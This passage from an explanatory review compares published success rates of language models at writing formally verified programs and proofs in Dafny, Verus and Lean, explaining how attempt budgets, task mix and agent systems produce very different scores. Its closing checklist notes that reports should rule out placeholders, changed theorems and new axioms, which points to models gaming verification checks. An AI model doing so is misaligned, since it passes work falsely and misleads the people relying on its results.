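Each of these rates combines nine models and counts a task as solved if any of them solved it. The best single model reached 67.5% in Dafny, 30.9% in Verus and 17.9% in Lean. For most tasks, models had five attempts, with error messages in between. The mix of tasks also varied by language, and many specifications were machine translations from another language, so the rates do not show that the same task is three times easier in Dafny than in Lean. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of the successes, about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had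 poor translations.

The Lean rate also averages over collections with very different success rates. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) selected three of them for new tests. In 2025 the nine models together had solved 12.9% of the tasks on arithmetic with large numbers, 25.4% of those from VERINA, and 44.2% of those from a collection originally written for Verus.

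Newer work has far surpassed these results on the VERINA tasks. In 2026 WybeCoder, using only Claude Opus 4.5, solved 74.1% of them, nearly three times as many as the nine earlier models combined. The 82.2% rate in Dafny could not rise nearly as much. For proof-only tasks in Dafny, the best published result had already risen from 68% in June 2024 to 89% for a single model in the 2025 study. The 2025 rates are a useful record of that year's models but poor estimates of what current systems can do.

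### Why some scores are near 100% and others below 10%

The same model can score very differently depending on how many attempts it is allowed. On DafnyBench, GPT-5.5 verified 54.6% of the programs in one attempt and 88.9% in Breen and colleagues' system, which allowed up to 20 attempts with feedback. On a sample of 200 VeriContest problems, its success rate at adding proofs rose from 14.5% with one round of repair to 48.5% with ten.

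Repairing a failed attempt can also give a different success rate from starting again. Ten fresh attempts at those VeriContest proofs succeeded on only 20.5% of the problems. For GPT-OSS-120B on AlgoVeri, however, repair did no better than new attempts with the same budget. A report that mentions only "ten attempts" omits whether the model could use earlier attempts to improve later ones.

Some of the widest differences between reported rates on the same tasks are on VERINA. In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues had each model write one program per task and then make up to 50 attempts to prove it correct. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15.3% of the tasks and GPT-5.1 on 18.5%. WybeCoder got a much higher score from an older Claude model, but gave it a larger budget and allowed it to revise the program. Amrollahi and colleagues also limited each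 reply to 4,096 tokens, which may have lowered their models' scores.

Over half of all the programs passed their tests but ended with neither a proof nor a counterexample, so the models' low scores do not mean that most of the programs were wrong. The models never proved a program wrong if it had passed its tests. *Eureka* (2026) also shows the effect of the surrounding system. General models proved at most 19.6% of the VERINA tasks even with 128 attempts each, while every agent system in its comparison proved at least 84.7%.

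The table puts several of these results side by side.

| Result | Given to the model | Size of the task | Budget | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EasyProver on VERINA | Specification and program | One small program | Search with many agents | 100% settled |
| WybeCoder on VERINA, Claude Opus 4.5 | Specification | One small program | 16 attempts of up to 32 turns | 74.1% |
| VeriSoftBench, Gemini 3 Pro | Theorem and full repository | A proof inside a large project | 8 attempts, 3 repairs each | 34.8% |
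| VeriContest proofs, GPT-5.5 | Specification and program | One competition problem | 1 attempt | 13.8% |
| AlgoVeri in Lean, Gemini 3 Flash | Description and specification | One textbook algorithm | 15 rounds | 7.8% |
| VeriContest end to end, GPT-5.5 | Prose | One competition problem | 1 attempt | 6.8% |

The highest and lowest scores are compatible because EasyProver only had to find proofs and had a far larger budget, while GPT-5.5 had one attempt to write all three parts from prose. A coding agent running GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier model, wrote many of VeriContest's reference proofs, using repeated feedback from Verus and help from human experts. The 6.8% therefore does not mean that the other problems are beyond current systems.

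Even a perfect score may show only that a benchmark has become too easy. EasyProver left almost half of the new statements about translated Rust programs unresolved. Benchmark builders also tend to leave out what they cannot prove. VeriContest dropped 354 problems that neither the agent nor the experts could verify in the time allowed, so a score of 100% would not cover such problems.

### What a report should state

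A report of a verification rate should state:

- what the model received and what it had to write;
- whether the percentage is a share of tasks, attempts or accepted programs;
- whether refutations and proofs that a specification is impossible count as successes;
- which models ran, how many attempts and repairs they had, what this cost, and whether the score combines several models;
- how the researchers compared the specifications with the original requests, and how many accepted results failed that comparison;
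- how they ruled out placeholders, changed theorems and new axioms, as Yao and colleagues did for both their own system and its competitors;
- what still rests on trust. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which tests proofs of fixes to real software, names two such points: that its axioms are sound, and that the code it runs matches the code it verified.
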